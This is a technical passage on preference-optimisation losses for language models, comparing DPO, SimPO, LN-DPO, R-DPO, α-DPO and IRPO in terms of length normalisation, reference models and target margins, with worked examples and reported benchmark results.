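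In this scheme, SimPO is DPO with an invented reference model that makes every winner more probable than its loser by a fixed factor. In the SimPO notation above, that factor is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ on length-normalised probabilities. No such model exists for some datasets. If the data contain the preferences A over B, B over C and A over C, the first two pairs make A more probable than C by the square of the factor, but the third requires the factor itself. Richardson and colleagues therefore exclude data with such triples or with cycles. The SimPO loss is still well defined on these data, so the restriction applies only to the interpretation.

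The scheme allows about 4.3 billion losses when there are four probabilities to combine, as in DPO, though most are presumably useless. Richardson and colleagues tried a few of the losses without a reference model on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best of them counts the first row of the table for the winner alone. A reward model scored its responses at least as high as CPO's on 52.0% of prompts, which shows rough parity at best because ties count as wins. Another variant uses every combination and counts "neither valid" in the winner's favour. The policy can satisfy this loss by making both responses improbable, and both probabilities fell towards zero in training. Its win rate was 46.0%. Richardson and colleagues left the variants with a reference model, including the one derived from ORPO, for future experiments.

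## Dividing log-probabilities by length

Without a reference model, length can dominate the comparison of summed log-probabilities, as it does in the running example. SimPO, ORPO and LN-DPO avoid this by dividing each response's sum by its number of tokens. The division takes little code, but it invalidates a step in the DPO derivation and changes which policy is optimal.

### How length enters a summed score

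If the example's lengths were swapped, with 100 tokens in the winner and 200 in the loser, and the averages stayed the same, the summed loss without a reference would have an argument of $0.1\times(-100+240)=14$ at $\beta=0.1$. The pair's weight would be about one in a million, compared with 0.9997 for the original lengths. A policy trained on both pairs would therefore learn almost entirely from the one with the long winner, which raises the probability of a long response and lowers that of a short one. Meng and colleagues argue that when the winner is longer, a summed score makes the model inflate the probabilities of longer sequences, which increases the risk of degeneration.

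The SimPO paper tested the effect of the division by training a model without it. When the winner was the shorter response, this model tended to give it a lower average log-probability than the loser, as one would expect if such pairs carry almost no weight. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for standard SimPO. The model trained without the division also wrote long, repetitive text.

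DPO's correlation was 0.59. Its reference model removes part of the length effect, because a long response has a low summed log-probability under both models and much of this cancels in the log-ratio. The log-ratio is still a sum of per-token changes, so it can grow with length. But the correlation doesn't directly measure how long a model's responses are, and Meng and colleagues note that their DPO models' responses were about as long as their SimPO models' responses, or slightly shorter.

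DPO can nevertheless make answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets whose winners are only slightly longer than their losers. Winners average 79.6 tokens and losers 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the TL;DR summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ made them longer still. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues argue that the small length bias in the labels is only part of the cause and that DPO's loss itself relies on length.

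Meng and colleagues also average to match the training score to the quantity that guides generation. DPO scores a response relative to a reference model that is not used after training. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own score, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half. The argument is strongest for beam search, which keeps several partial responses and commonly ranks them by average log-probability. Ordinary sampling draws each token according to its probability, so the chance of producing a given response depends on the sum of its token log-probabilities.

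### LN-DPO and its gradient

LN-DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

LN-DPO's gradient multiplies each response's $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by $1/|y|$, as the first section showed. Since $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, each response contributes the average of its token gradients. DPO gives every token in the pair the same influence, whereas LN-DPO gives both responses the same total influence, split evenly among each response's tokens. In the running example, DPO multiplies each token's gradient by 0.0076, which adds up to 1.52 over the winner's 200 tokens and 0.76 over the loser's 100. Under LN-DPO with $\beta=2$ and a pair weight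 of 0.426, the total for each response is $0.426\times2=0.85$.

Zhao and colleagues describe the factor $1/|y|$ as a discount on the longer sequence and report that LN-DPO models wrote shorter answers than DPO models at every $\beta$ they tried. But the discount also applies to long losers. If the loser is the longer response, LN-DPO pushes each of its tokens down less than the equivalent tokens of a short loser, so the factor does not always discourage length.

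Dividing by length also changes the scale of $\beta$. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and averaged versions of both. The best $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. (Their main text gives the increase as tenfold, but these values imply a factor of 30.) A thirtyfold increase is about what one would expect from the division, since the summaries average 35 to 38 tokens by Park and colleagues' count and the $\beta$ values searched were roughly a factor of three apart.

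### A reference that treats all tokens alike

The previous section showed that DPO turns into CPO's preference term when the reference gives every response the same probability. A similar result connects LN-DPO to SimPO, but it uses a reference model that gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary probability $1/V$ at every step, whatever the prompt. One of these tokens ends the response, so a response of $n$ tokens, counting the end token, has probability $V^{-n}$.

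Unlike the uniform distribution over responses, this is a proper distribution even if length has no limit. There are $(V-1)^{n-1}$ possible responses of $n$ tokens, because only the last token can be the end token, and the probabilities add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(V-1)^{n-1}V^{-n}=\frac{1}{V}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\frac{V-1}{V}}=1.$$

With this reference, LN-DPO's score for a response is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{V^{-|y|}}=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log V.$$

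The constant $\beta\log V$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. LN-DPO with a token-uniform reference is therefore identical to SimPO with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma=0$. With $V=128{,}000$, $\log V$ is 11.76, and the scores in the running example are $2\times(-1.0+11.76)=21.52$ and $2\times(-1.2+11.76)=21.12$. They differ by 0.4, which is the argument of SimPO's sigmoid before the margin is subtracted.

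The losses also coincide on a given dataset under the weaker condition that the reference gives both responses in each pair the same average log-probability. An SFT model generally doesn't meet this condition. In the example, its averages differ by 0.05, so LN-DPO's argument is 0.3 instead of 0.4.

The equivalence holds only if the code counts tokens consistently. If it includes the end token in the probability but not in $|y|$, the score gains an extra $\beta\log V/|y|$, which doesn't cancel. If the lengths in the example left out the end token, the extra term would lower the argument by 0.12.

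Each of the two uniform references suits only one kind of score. The table gives the argument of the loss for each combination of reference and score, where $N$ is the number of possible responses when length is capped.

| Reference | Summed log-ratios (DPO) | Averaged log-ratios (LN-DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Every response equally likely, $1/N$ | CPO's preference term | SimPO with $\gamma=0$, plus $\beta\log N\left(\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}-\frac{1}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\right)$ |
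| Every token equally likely, $V^{-\lvert y\rvert}$ | CPO's preference term, plus $\beta\log V\,(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)$ | SimPO with $\gamma=0$ |

The extra terms can be large. With $\beta=0.1$ and $V=128{,}000$, each token of length difference changes the argument of ordinary DPO by 1.18. For the running example, the argument becomes $0.1\times(-80+100\times11.76)\approx110$, and the pair weight is practically zero. If the lengths were reversed, the argument would be about −104 and the weight practically 1. DPO with this reference would therefore learn almost only from pairs whose winner is shorter, and would favour short responses regardless of content.

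This matters for the account of SimPO that Sun, Zhang and colleagues give in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). They define a framework (RPO) that trains the gap between two summed log-ratios to match a target gap from an explicit reward model. DPO is the case where the target gap is infinite. Their table of special cases includes SimPO with $\gamma=0$ and gives its reference as $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\propto|y|$, which they note in a footnote is not a valid probability distribution.

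The footnote is right for most constants of proportionality. The exception is $-\log V$, which gives the token-uniform model above. A larger problem is that RPO sums its log-ratios, so a reference of this form adds a multiple of $|y_w|-|y_l|$ to the loss's argument instead of dividing the log-probabilities by length. To produce SimPO's score at the same $\beta$, the reference would need to satisfy $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=(1-1/|y|)\log\pi(y\mid x)$, up to a constant for each prompt. This reference changes whenever the policy does, so it cannot be a frozen model. SimPO fits the framework if the log-ratios are averaged, and the token-uniform model is then a valid reference.

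### An explicit length penalty

A loss can also discourage length by adding a term for it, as Park and colleagues' R-DPO does. They start from the RLHF objective and subtract a cost $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The DPO derivation works as before, with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Solving for the original reward gives

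$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The partition function still cancels, and the argument of the logistic function is DPO's argument plus $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$.

The length penalty has a plus sign in the loss because people's preferences depend on $r$, which includes whatever they like about long answers, whereas the policy should maximise $r-\alpha|y|$. The length term accounts for part of the preference for a longer winner, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. With $\alpha=0.01$, the argument in the running example rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and the weight falls from 0.076 to 0.029. If the winner were 100 tokens shorter than the loser and DPO's argument were still 2.5, R-DPO's would be 1.5 and the weight 0.18. Zhao and colleagues write the penalised reward as $r-\alpha|y|$, which is the correct quantity to maximise, but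 using it as the score in a preference loss would reverse the effect.

R-DPO is also a special case of DPO. Moving the term $\alpha|y|$ inside the log-ratio changes the reference to one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, each extra token reduces a response's relative probability under this new reference by about 10%. The token-uniform reference in a summed loss likewise adds an R-DPO penalty, with $\alpha=\beta\log V$, to CPO's preference term. At $\beta=0.1$ this penalty is 1.18 per token, more than a hundred times the value Park and colleagues used for dialogue.

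In their experiments, the penalty kept response lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. At a fixed $\beta$, it slightly raised win rates on dialogue and slightly lowered them on summarisation, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate long answers higher, so keeping the win rate at a shorter length is a fairly good result. The benefit was clearer when comparing runs with similar output lengths. Models with a lower $\beta$ and a length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarisation than unpenalised DPO at $\beta=0.5$. They had also moved further from the reference model in KL divergence, so restricting length is not the same as restricting overall change.

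Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a suitable $\alpha$, maximising a reward divided by length is equivalent to maximising the reward with a length penalty. This is true for picking the single best response. If $\alpha$ is the highest value of $r/|y|$, then $r-\alpha|y|$ is zero for the responses that reach this value and negative for all others. But no choice of $\alpha$ makes R-DPO and LN-DPO the same loss on data with varied lengths. R-DPO's length term does not depend on the policy, so it changes only the pair weight, while LN-DPO also changes the balance between the winner's and the loser's gradients.

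*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* instead describes training a reward model on additional data so that it learns to distinguish preferences about content from requirements about length. A version of DPO uses the same idea.

### Why the partition function no longer cancels

R-DPO keeps DPO's derivation intact, but LN-DPO does not. In DPO, the reward is the scaled log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both responses to a prompt. Dividing this whole expression by length leaves the term

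$$\beta\log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

in the difference between winner and loser. It vanishes only if the responses have the same length or $Z(x)=1$. In the running example with DPO's $\beta=0.1$, the length-normalised log-ratios contribute $0.1\times0.15=0.015$ to the difference. If $\beta\log Z(x)$ were 3, the leftover term would be −0.015 and would cancel this exactly.

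Adding a constant to the reward of every response doesn't affect preferences in the Bradley–Terry model, but it adds the same constant to $\beta\log Z(x)$, so that term can take any value. The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, but if each reward is first divided by the response's length, it no longer cancels for responses of different lengths and favours one length over another. LN-DPO ignores the leftover term, so deriving DPO and then dividing by length doesn't justify the LN-DPO loss.

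The alternative is to start from the score that LN-DPO uses and ask which policy it implies. This needs only algebra and does not rest on a published theorem. Suppose that

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels in every pair. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_c(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right).$$

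The constant $c(x)$ must make the probabilities sum to one, because there is no separate partition function. Increasing it lowers the probability of every response, so at most one value works. If response length is capped, exactly one value works, and it lies between the lowest and highest rewards. Every reward function then corresponds to a policy, up to a constant for each prompt, so LN-DPO can represent every reward that DPO can. But the two losses assign different policies to the same reward.

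### Reward per token

To see what $\pi_c$ optimises, take any other policy $\pi$ and write out its KL divergence from $\pi_c$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[|y|\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)\Big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|y|\,r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|y|\big]}\;\le\;c(x),$$

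with equality only when $\pi=\pi_c$. On the left, every token of a response earns the reward $r$, the KL penalty is subtracted once, and the result is divided by the expected number of tokens. So $c(x)$ is the highest regularised reward per token that any policy can achieve, and $\pi_c$ is the policy that achieves it. RLHF counts $r$ once per response and doesn't divide by length.

A small example shows the practical difference. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model, and $\beta=2$.

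| Response | Tokens | Reward | Probability under $\pi_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | 100 | 1.1 | 43% |
| Long and good | 200 | 1.1 | 56% |
| Short and bad | 100 | 1.0 | 0.3% |

Here $c$ is about 1.095. The RLHF optimum would keep the two good responses equally likely, because they have the same reward and the same reference probability. The length-normalised optimum makes the longer one more likely, because the amount by which the reward exceeds $c$ is multiplied by the response's length, and the longer response has twice as many tokens. When the reward is below $c$, the shorter response is more likely instead. For example, a response with reward 1.0 keeps about 0.9% of its reference probability if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.008% if it has 200.

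Length normalisation therefore removes length from the comparison between two responses but not from the optimal policy, where good responses gain from being long and bad ones from being short. Consistent with the effect on bad responses, *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues) reports that models trained with length normalisation can satisfy the loss by shortening low-quality responses instead of learning from their content. The derivation may explain this, but its optimum assumes unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy that can be any distribution. Training on a fixed dataset may produce the same behaviour for other reasons.

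Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the same reward differently. They start from the fact that supervised fine-tuning averages its loss over tokens while preference losses do not. They define an operation $F$ that replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and rescales the results to sum to one. They apply $F$ to the reference model, find the usual KL-regularised optimum and then undo $F$. This gives a reward equal to the length-normalised log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z$ combines the constants from each step. It is the equation above with $c(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$.

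Grinsztajn and colleagues state that the inverse of $F$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{|y|}$, but this is incorrect when responses differ in length. For example, if the only possible responses have one and two tokens, each with probability 0.5, $F$ changes their probabilities to 0.414 and 0.586. Raising each to the power of its length and rescaling gives 0.547 and 0.453 instead of the original 0.5 each. The correct inverse multiplies each probability by a constant before raising it to the power, so the constant affects long responses more, just as $c(x)$ does in $\pi_c$. The error doesn't affect the reward or the loss, because Grinsztajn and colleagues derive both by applying $F$ to both sides of an equation and never use the explicit inverse. Their derivation also needs a cap on response length, because geometric means don't shrink as responses get longer, and without a cap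 their sum over all possible responses is infinite.

In their experiments, policies trained with the averaged losses earned higher rewards at a given length during the first one and a half epochs. But by the end of the second epoch, they were producing longer summaries than policies trained with the standard losses, and some of these summaries finished with endless punctuation. Dividing by length therefore did not prevent the policy from exploiting length.

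The same reading applies to SimPO with $\gamma=0$ through the token-uniform reference. The KL divergence from that reference is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[|y|]\log V-\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, so the ratio to maximise becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|y|\,r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|y|\big]}.$$

This is reward plus entropy, per token. Length normalisation follows exactly from this per-token version of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so only the margin $\gamma$ is left to explain. Çağatan and Akgün were right that it doesn't follow from the version with one reward per response. The per-token version can also have an optimum when length is unlimited, because raising $c$ shrinks each term of the sum exponentially in the length of the response.

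### Length normalisation in released models

The Allen Institute for AI used LN-DPO for its Tülu 3 models in 2024, and Liquid AI used length-normalised preference losses for LFM2 in 2025. Meng and colleagues released SimPO versions of several open models. In September 2024, their version of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

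Some developers don't divide by length. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with the original form of RPO, whose score is a summed log-ratio. Sun and colleagues still recommended an RPO loss with a summed score in 2025.

Readers can't always tell from a loss's name which version a developer used. The paper that introduced IPO tested it only on simple decision problems, not on language models, and didn't discuss averaging. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's implementation of IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. Experiments that used this implementation may therefore report results for "IPO" that come from a length-normalised loss, which has a different scale for $\beta$ and a different optimal policy from the summed version.

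## The target margin and its mixture with the reference

Length normalisation can come from a reference that treats all tokens alike, but SimPO's constant $\gamma$ cannot. The counterpart of $\gamma$ in DPO is the reference gap. If $\Delta$ is the summed policy gap and $g$ is the summed reference gap, DPO's argument is $\beta\Delta-\beta g$, so DPO is CPO's preference term with a margin of $\beta g$, as the first section noted. Similarly, LN-DPO is SimPO's score with a margin of $\beta\bar g$, where the bar marks a gap between averages over tokens. SimPO replaces $\beta\bar g$ with $\gamma$, so it differs from LN-DPO only in using a constant margin instead of one computed from the reference model for each pair.

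DPO's margins vary widely from pair to pair. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the summed reference gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of UltraFeedback pairs and found a standard deviation of 46.69. At $\beta=0.1$, this gives DPO's margins a standard deviation of about 4.7. Lowering a pair's margin by that much, with the policy gap unchanged, can reduce its weight from 0.5 to 0.009. SimPO gives every pair the same margin, usually between 0.5 and 1.5.

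Length probably accounts for much of this spread. Adding 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 lowers a response's summed log-probability by 50. In the running example, the reference model's average log-probability per token is 0.05 higher for the winner than for the loser, but the summed reference gap is −105 because the winner has twice as many tokens. The pair's margin is −10.5 under DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and +0.1 under LN-DPO with $\beta=2$. A negative summed gap is therefore weak evidence that the reference model's preference conflicts with the label.

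### An invented reference for SimPO

Zhao and colleagues go in the other direction, from LN-DPO to SimPO, using the same invented reference as Richardson and colleagues. This reference is a policy $\pi_\gamma$ whose average log-probability is higher for the winner than for the loser by the same amount in every pair. With it, LN-DPO has a constant margin and becomes SimPO.

Their paper sets the ratio of the two length-normalised probabilities to $e^{\gamma}$. LN-DPO multiplies the reference gap, which is the log of this ratio, by $\beta$, so the ratio must be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ to give a margin of $\gamma$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the correct gap is 0.25 per token. The printed ratio gives a gap of 0.5, which would double the margin to 1.

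If both SimPO and LN-DPO have a reference, one can interpolate between them. Zhao and colleagues take a geometric mixture with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_\gamma(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha},$$

and use it as the reference in LN-DPO. Logarithms turn the product into a weighted sum, so the argument of the logistic function is

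$$z=\beta\bar\Delta-\alpha\beta\bar g-(1-\alpha)\gamma.$$

This is SimPO at $\alpha=0$ and LN-DPO at $\alpha=1$. In the running example, with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the scaled policy gap is 0.4 throughout and only the margin changes:

| $\alpha$ | Margin | Argument $z$ | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
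| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.450 |
| 1 (LN-DPO) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.426 |

The loss is simple to compute, but $\pi_\gamma$ is a strange reference model. Its probabilities depend on the preference labels, unlike an SFT model's, because swapping the label on a pair reverses which response $\pi_\gamma$ must favour. It is also unspecified for responses outside the dataset. A KL penalty towards $\pi_\gamma$ would average over all the responses the policy can generate, so the construction does not determine which policy SimPO stays close to.

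For some datasets, such as the ranked triples that Richardson and colleagues exclude, $\pi_\gamma$ cannot exist. It also cannot exist when annotators disagree about just two responses, because a pair that appears with both labels would need a gap of both 0.25 and −0.25. Data with a single labelled pair per prompt, like those Meng and colleagues built, avoid both problems, because one can always choose suitable probabilities for the two responses and spread the remaining probability over others.

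The mixture also has a normalisation problem. To be a probability distribution, the product must be divided by its sum over all responses, $C(x)$. This constant would cancel in DPO, but after length normalisation it leaves the term $\beta\log C(x)\,(1/|y_w|-1/|y_l|)$ in the argument, just as the partition function does. Zhao and colleagues' formula omits this term. If $\log C(x)$ were −10 in the running example, it would be 0.1, a quarter of the distance between SimPO and LN-DPO.

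None of this affects the identity between the losses. The margin $\alpha\beta\bar g+(1-\alpha)\gamma$ is well defined for any preference pairs, including triples and contradictory labels, and it does not have to come from a policy. It gives SimPO exactly at $\alpha=0$ and LN-DPO exactly at $\alpha=1$. The stronger claim that SimPO is an instance of LN-DPO with some reference model fails, so SimPO cannot inherit DPO's derivation in this way.

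The identity implies that raising $\alpha$ with $\gamma$ fixed brings in the reference gap and shrinks the constant at the same time. Zhao and colleagues tune $\alpha$ this way, after choosing $\gamma$ with $\alpha=0$. An intermediate $\alpha$ did better than either extreme in their experiments, but the gain could come from either change.

### Why the margin is not a home advantage

Meng and colleagues note that the margin is called home advantage in Bradley–Terry models, and Zhao and colleagues use the same term. In sport, the home team is known before the match. If A plays at home with an advantage $h$ and leads B by $d$ in strength, A wins with probability $\sigma(d+h)$ and B with probability $\sigma(-d-h)$, and these sum to one. A preference dataset would have this kind of home advantage if annotators tended to favour whichever response they saw first.

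SimPO's margin instead works against whichever response turns out to be the winner. If $d$ is now A's scaled score minus B's, the loss treats the probability of the label "A preferred" as $\sigma(d-\gamma)$ and that of "B preferred" as $\sigma(-d-\gamma)$. For any positive $\gamma$,

$$\sigma(-d-\gamma)<\sigma(-d+\gamma)=1-\sigma(d-\gamma),$$

so the two probabilities sum to less than one. With $d=0$ and $\gamma=1$, each is 0.27 and the remaining 0.46 belongs to neither outcome. One could assign it to ties, but annotators who have to pick a winner never produce any.

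In DPO, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the reference gap along with that of the policy gap, so the two outcomes have probabilities $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, which sum to one. $\beta g$ is closer to a home advantage than $\gamma$ is, because it is tied to the responses and not to the label. In Zhao and colleagues' mixture, the two probabilities sum to less than one whenever the constant part $(1-\alpha)\gamma$ is positive.

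The missing probability distorts what the policy learns about the strength of a preference. Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer A and the dataset contains both labels in these proportions. The expected loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d-\gamma)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d-\gamma).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $p\,\sigma(\gamma-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(d+\gamma)$. With $k=p/(1-p)$ for the odds, this is a quadratic equation in $e^{d}$, and its positive solution is

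$$e^{d}=\tfrac12\Big[(k-1)e^{\gamma}+\sqrt{(k-1)^2e^{2\gamma}+4k}\,\Big].$$

For $\gamma=0$ the right-hand side is $k$, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of the preference, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. At 75% agreement $k=3$, and this gap is $\ln 3=1.10$. With $\gamma=1$ the right-hand side becomes $e+\sqrt{e^2+3}=5.94$, and the fitted gap rises to $\ln 5.94=1.78$.

| Annotators who prefer A | Log-odds | Fitted gap with $\gamma=1$ | Preference implied by the fitted gap |
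|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 96% |

The order of the two responses is still correct, and stronger preferences produce larger gaps. But the gaps no longer add up across pairs. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 90% prefer A to C. The fitted gaps for the first two comparisons sum to 3.56, while the table gives 3.10 for the third. Gaps between scores have to add up, so no policy can match all three. Even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, training produces a compromise between them.

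Many preference datasets label each pair only once, so an individual pair has no label proportions to fit, and its loss keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows, with or without a margin. $\gamma$ then matters mainly through the pair weight. When $d$ is large, the weight is roughly $e^{\gamma-d}$, so $\gamma=1$ makes it about 2.7 times as large as $\gamma=0$ does at the same gap. Losing calibration matters most to someone who wants to use the policy's scores to measure how strongly people prefer one response.

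### Discarding, strengthening or adapting the reference

Researchers disagree about where the margin should come from. Meng and colleagues drop the reference model because it takes up memory and is not used in generation. They acknowledge that SimPO therefore has no KL penalty. In their experience, a small learning rate, preference data from varied domains and the robustness of large models are enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, and they report a low KL divergence after training.

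Liu and colleagues defend the reference model and argue that a stronger one can improve DPO. TR-DPO updates the reference model during training so that it does not fall too far behind the policy. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares TR-DPO with DPO and SimPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On all four models, TR-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO. It beat SimPO by about one point on both Llama models but lost to it by two points or slightly more on both Mistral models.

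A third group of methods adapts the margin to each pair. ODPO (DPO with an offset) keeps the SFT reference and adds a margin that is larger when the winner is much better than the loser. This requires data on how strong the preference is, which a label that only marks the winner does not provide. Two other methods try to derive the adjustment from the policy or the preference data.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *α-DPO*, replace the reference in DPO with

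$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=U(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is a uniform distribution and $\alpha$ has a different role from the mixture weight above. The margin becomes $\gamma+\alpha M$, where $M=\beta(\Delta-g)$ is DPO's own argument. At $\alpha=0$, with length-normalised scores, the loss is SimPO.

Wu and colleagues derive $\gamma$ as $\beta$ times the difference between $\log U(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log U(y_l\mid x)$. If $U$ gives both responses the same probability, this difference is zero. If $U$ gives every token the same probability, the difference depends on the lengths of the two responses. Neither case yields a positive constant, so $\gamma$ still has to be chosen separately.

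They also describe $\alpha=1$ as bringing in the ratio of policy to reference "as in DPO". Substituting it gives an argument of

$$\beta\Delta-\gamma-\beta(\Delta-g)=\beta g-\gamma.$$

The policy gap has cancelled, and the reference gap has the opposite sign from the one in DPO. For the running example with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, DPO's argument is 2.5 and the argument here is −10.5. The policy can still learn, because Wu and colleagues treat the margin as a constant when computing the gradient, but the pair weight would depend only on the reference model. So α-DPO connects to SimPO at one end but does not reach DPO at the other.

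The trained version stays close to SimPO. It standardises $M$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset, so a pair one standard deviation above the mean has a target margin of $\gamma+\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, that is 0.1 more than SimPO's margin. The adjustment raises the target for pairs on which the policy has already gained most over the reference, so those pairs keep more weight than under SimPO. In DPO, the same gain reduces a pair's weight.

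Wu and colleagues also prove that, for small $\alpha$ and up to a correction term, their loss is a lower bound on an online version of the SimPO loss. They conclude that the resulting policy will not perform worse than one trained on the online loss. This does not follow, because the online loss can be high even when a lower bound on it is low. Such a guarantee would need an upper bound, like the one Xu and colleagues sought for CPO.

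*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) learns the margin from the preference data. Its objective keeps the policy close to the unknown policy that generated the winners and penalises responses that are probable under the policy that generated the losers. The resulting loss depends on these two policies only through their ratio. The paper estimates this ratio by training a discriminator, which predicts whether a response was a winner or a loser. It then sets the margin to $\beta$ times the difference between the discriminator's log-odds for the two responses.

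IRPO can be seen as DPO with a reference proportional to this ratio. Unlike $\pi_\gamma$, the discriminator can score any response without using the pair's label, although it was trained on such labels. IRPO's margin changes sign when the labels are swapped, so it avoids the calibration problem of a constant $\gamma$.

The length-normalised version of IRPO divides the discriminator's log-odds by response length, which makes the margin small. In the running example, suppose the discriminator gives the winner an 80% chance of being a winner and the loser 20%. The log-odds are then 1.39 and −1.39, and the margin at $\beta=2$ is $2\times(1.39/200+1.39/100)=0.04$, less than a tenth of SimPO's 0.5. For long responses, this version is therefore close to SimPO without a margin, unless the discriminator is extremely confident.

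Jang and colleagues tuned each method and compared the best runs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The two Llama settings start from the same model, but different reward models ranked their preference pairs.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | IRPO, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.0 | 43.5 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, second ranking | 46.6 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
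| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 28.0 |

SimPO's fixed margin had the best result in three of the four settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, it also beat α-DPO in all four settings. These results don't support the claim that a pair-specific margin is generally better, at least when it is set in either of the two ways tested here.

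The stronger argument for IRPO is that it takes less time to tune. SimPO's results were sensitive to $\gamma$, and Jang and colleagues reported that searching 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ took 27 hours on 16 GPUs. IRPO's search covered three values of $\beta$ and took 11 hours, including the time to train the discriminator. The search for α-DPO took 48 hours.

### Premature satisfaction

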